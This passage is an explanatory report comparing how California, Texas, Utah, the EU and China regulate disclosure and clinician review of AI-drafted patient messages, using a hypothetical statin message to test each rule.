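Bonta's 2026 California bill, AB 1979, bars clinics from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence (enacted text in GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026). Automated messages that involve no professional judgement, such as reminders and alerts about new entries in a record, remain legal. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

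AB 1979 also requires clinics to take "reasonable steps" so that clinicians can still exercise independent judgement when AI informs their care. An earlier version would have required clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on an AI's output, but legislators removed that requirement in July. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. Its opponents included Epic, which makes the drafting tool used in most of the hospital studies. Opponents said the bill was too rigid and didn't distinguish AI that informs a decision from AI that replaces one.

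The final wording protects a doctor's ability to use her own judgement but doesn't require her to use it. It doesn't make a patient safer if the doctor has time to check a draft but only glances at it before sending it.

### Texas and Utah

Texas has two relevant laws, and neither exempts reviewed messages. HB 149, now part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to the use of AI "in relation to health care service or treatment". The provider must tell the patient about the AI use by the first day of the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The disclosure must be conspicuous and in plain language, but it can be a link to a web page.

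The disclosure must tell a patient that she is "interacting with" an AI system, but it is unclear whether reading an AI-drafted message that her doctor approved counts as interacting with AI. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as applying when the patient interacts with an AI system, which would leave out most AI-drafted replies. Read literally, however, the law applies to any AI used in her care, including software that helps read a scan. No court appears to have decided between these readings.

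Even on the literal reading, the patient may get only one notice, among the forms at her first visit. If she gets a message about her liver six months later, she won't be able to tell from that notice whether AI drafted it.

The other law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, has applied since September 2025 to clinicians who use AI for diagnosis, including to recommend treatment based on a patient's record. They must review the records that AI creates and also tell patients about the AI, whereas California lets review replace disclosure. The Texas law doesn't specify when or how clinicians must tell patients.

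In "high-risk" exchanges, Utah requires licensed professionals to tell patients that they are interacting with generative AI. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these exchanges include collecting health data and giving medical advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. If the exchange is written, the notice must come before it starts. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens' *Utah SB 226 Compliance Chart* (2025), the law requires a written notice even if a doctor tells a patient aloud that AI will write the recommendations.

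Utah has no separate exemption for reviewed messages, but it defines generative AI as producing its output "with limited or no human oversight". A careful review therefore probably takes a message outside the law, while a glance might count as limited oversight and leave the message covered. This distinction fits the risk to patients better than California's exemption does, although Utah doesn't define "limited" either.

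In Utah, a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must say so if the consumer clearly asks. Under the Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2025), mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI before anyone uses them, when a user returns after more than seven days, and whenever a user asks.

Other states may go further than California. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) describes a wave of legislation on patient communications that AI generated or "substantially drafted", in states including California, Colorado and New York. A law with that wording would cover reviewed drafts unless it exempted them.

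### The European Union's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides disclosure duties between the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them. Most of these duties have applied since August 2, 2026.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Developers must also add a machine-readable mark to AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Tools that only help with standard editing, such as correcting grammar, don't need to mark their output. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, gave developers of systems already on the market a few more months to add the marks. Its longer delays apply to high-risk AI systems, not to these rules.

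These marks are for software, so a patient reading a message won't see them. Organisations that use AI have to give a visible notice in fewer situations. They must disclose deepfakes, which would include the false videos of Professor Taylor-Robinson. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, which presumably include health. They don't have to disclose the text if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it and it has been through either human review or editorial control.

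If a German hospital posts an AI-written page about statins, the page needs a notice unless the hospital's editors have checked it and the hospital accepts responsibility for it. Unlike California's exception, this one requires someone to take responsibility for the text, which is what readers of anonymous health pages most lack. However, it doesn't require the reviewer to know any medicine.

Under both exceptions, readers can't tell whether a page or message without a notice is a person's work, AI text that someone checked, or AI text that should have had a notice.

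### One message under each set of rules

Suppose an LLM drafts the three-sentence message about the raised liver enzyme and the statin. Dr Shah could send the draft unread, send it after a glance, or delete most of it and write the advice herself. The table shows which of these messages need a notice.

| Rules | Sent unread | Sent after a glance | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 3030 | Notice at the top, and how to reach a person | The same, unless a glance counts as review | None |
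| Texas, HB 149, read literally | Notice by the first day of care | Notice by the first day of care | Notice by the first day of care |
| Texas, SB 1188, if this is diagnostic use | Dr Shah must tell the patient | Dr Shah must tell the patient | Dr Shah must tell the patient |
| Utah | Written notice beforehand, if the message is an interaction with AI | Unclear | Probably none |
| EU, Article 50 | No visible notice | No visible notice | No visible notice |

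California's law is difficult to apply if Dr Shah only glanced at the message. If she skimmed all three sentences, she could plausibly say that she had read and reviewed them, even if she never opened the test result. If she saw only the first line, she hadn't read the message, so the same text needs a notice.

The message Dr Shah didn't read could break other rules even if it carried a notice. SB 1188 requires Texas clinicians to review what the AI produced. In California, putting her name under advice she never saw might violate AB 489 by implying that a licensed person provided it. From January 2027, AB 1979 may also forbid software from interpreting a test and advising on a drug with no clinician involved. It is less clear whether the AI acts "independently" when a doctor presses "send" without reading the message, and nobody seems to have tested any of these arguments in court.

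Read literally, Texas law requires a notice for a rewritten message, where the ethical arguments for one are weakest. California law may not require a notice when a person has only glanced at the message, although that is when the patient has most reason to want one. Utah law comes closest to matching the notice to the amount of human checking, but its wording is too loose for a clinic to be sure what to do.

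In Europe, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a visible notice only if the patient is dealing with the AI directly, such as when the clinic's software answers her question by itself at night. A private message from Dr Shah doesn't need one, because the patient isn't talking to a chatbot and the message isn't published. National rules on informed consent may still apply.

### What professional bodies advise

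Professional bodies generally favour telling patients about AI use, but they give clinics little help with the wording. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, recommended in April 2024 guidance that doctors "should be required to maintain transparency" about their use of AI. The Medical Board of California quotes this passage.

The American Medical Association's 2023 principles call for disclosure when AI directly affects patient care or medical decisions, and for physicians to do a final review of anything AI writes on their behalf. Like SB 1188, they treat review and disclosure as separate duties. Unlike a message about parking, a message that advises a patient to stay on a drug probably needs a notice under these principles, even after a careful review.

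The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance advises hospitals to tell patients when AI directly affects their care and to obtain consent where appropriate. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance includes patient autonomy and transparency among its six principles for health AI. Both documents are too general to settle whether Dr Shah's message needs a disclosure line at the top.

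None of this guidance is binding by itself, but in states where doctors must disclose what a reasonable doctor normally would, a patient's lawyer could cite it in a lawsuit as evidence of that standard. The argument would be stronger if most hospitals followed the guidance, but many don't.

### The duty to inform in China

Chinese law starts from the doctor's duty to explain care rather than from a label on AI text. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) describes two levels of this duty in Article 1219 of the Civil Code. Doctors must always explain the patient's condition and the medical measures they are taking. For surgery and special examinations or treatments, they must also explain the risks and alternatives specifically and get the patient's explicit consent.

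Breaching the duty to inform patients can make a hospital liable even if the treatment was sound. Zhang describes a patient whose eyelid drooped after surgeons removed a benign growth in 1999. The surgery was appropriate, but the hospital hadn't warned the patient that it could rupture the muscle that lifts the eyelid. The court held that the failure to warn had denied the patient the chance to decide whether to have the operation. Zhang also cites research that found breaches of this duty in 13.72% of medical disputes, making them the second most common cause.

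Zhang argues that AI expands what doctors must explain. A doctor recommending a treatment would have to explain what the AI suggested, what that was based on, and why she accepted or rejected it. If she can't understand the system, she may become an "echo of the algorithm". She may also protect herself by handing over pages of technical detail that the patient can't follow, which would make the consent less informed.

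China currently sorts medical AI software by its risk, how well established it is, and whether it supports decisions. Regulators designed these categories to control devices, so they don't settle how much to tell patients. Zhang proposes four levels based on how much the AI decides for itself and how it affects the doctor-patient relationship. Each level would have its own duties to inform and rules on liability. Under such a scheme, an LLM that words a doctor's advice would presumably call for less explanation than one that chooses the advice. This is a more sensible dividing line than whether somebody reviewed the text, but a doctor who starts from an AI draft may not know how much of the decision was her own.

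### Enforcement

No regulator appears to have publicly penalised a clinic for leaving an AI notice off a patient's message. The laws are new, and a patient who doesn't know that AI wrote her message has no reason to complain.

Under HB 149, the Texas attorney general can seek $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that can be fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't. But the attorney general must first give the provider 60 days to fix the problem and can't sue if the provider fixes it. Patients can't sue under HB 149. Utah's fines are up to $2,500 for each violation. California enforces its law through its existing powers over licensed facilities and clinics, and through the medical boards for doctors.

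The April 2024 draft of AB 3030 would have protected providers from discipline by their licensing boards for failing to give the notice. The Assembly committee had this protection removed, arguing that it would encourage the use of AI and make patients less safe. The boards can therefore discipline providers, but the exemption for messages that a provider has reviewed makes violations hard to prove. If a doctor tells the board that she read a message, the patient has no way to disprove it.

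The hospital's software might have evidence of whether a doctor "read and reviewed" a draft. If a log showed that the doctor sent a 200-word draft three seconds after opening it, it would be hard to argue that the doctor had reviewed it. AB 3030 doesn't require hospitals to keep such a log.
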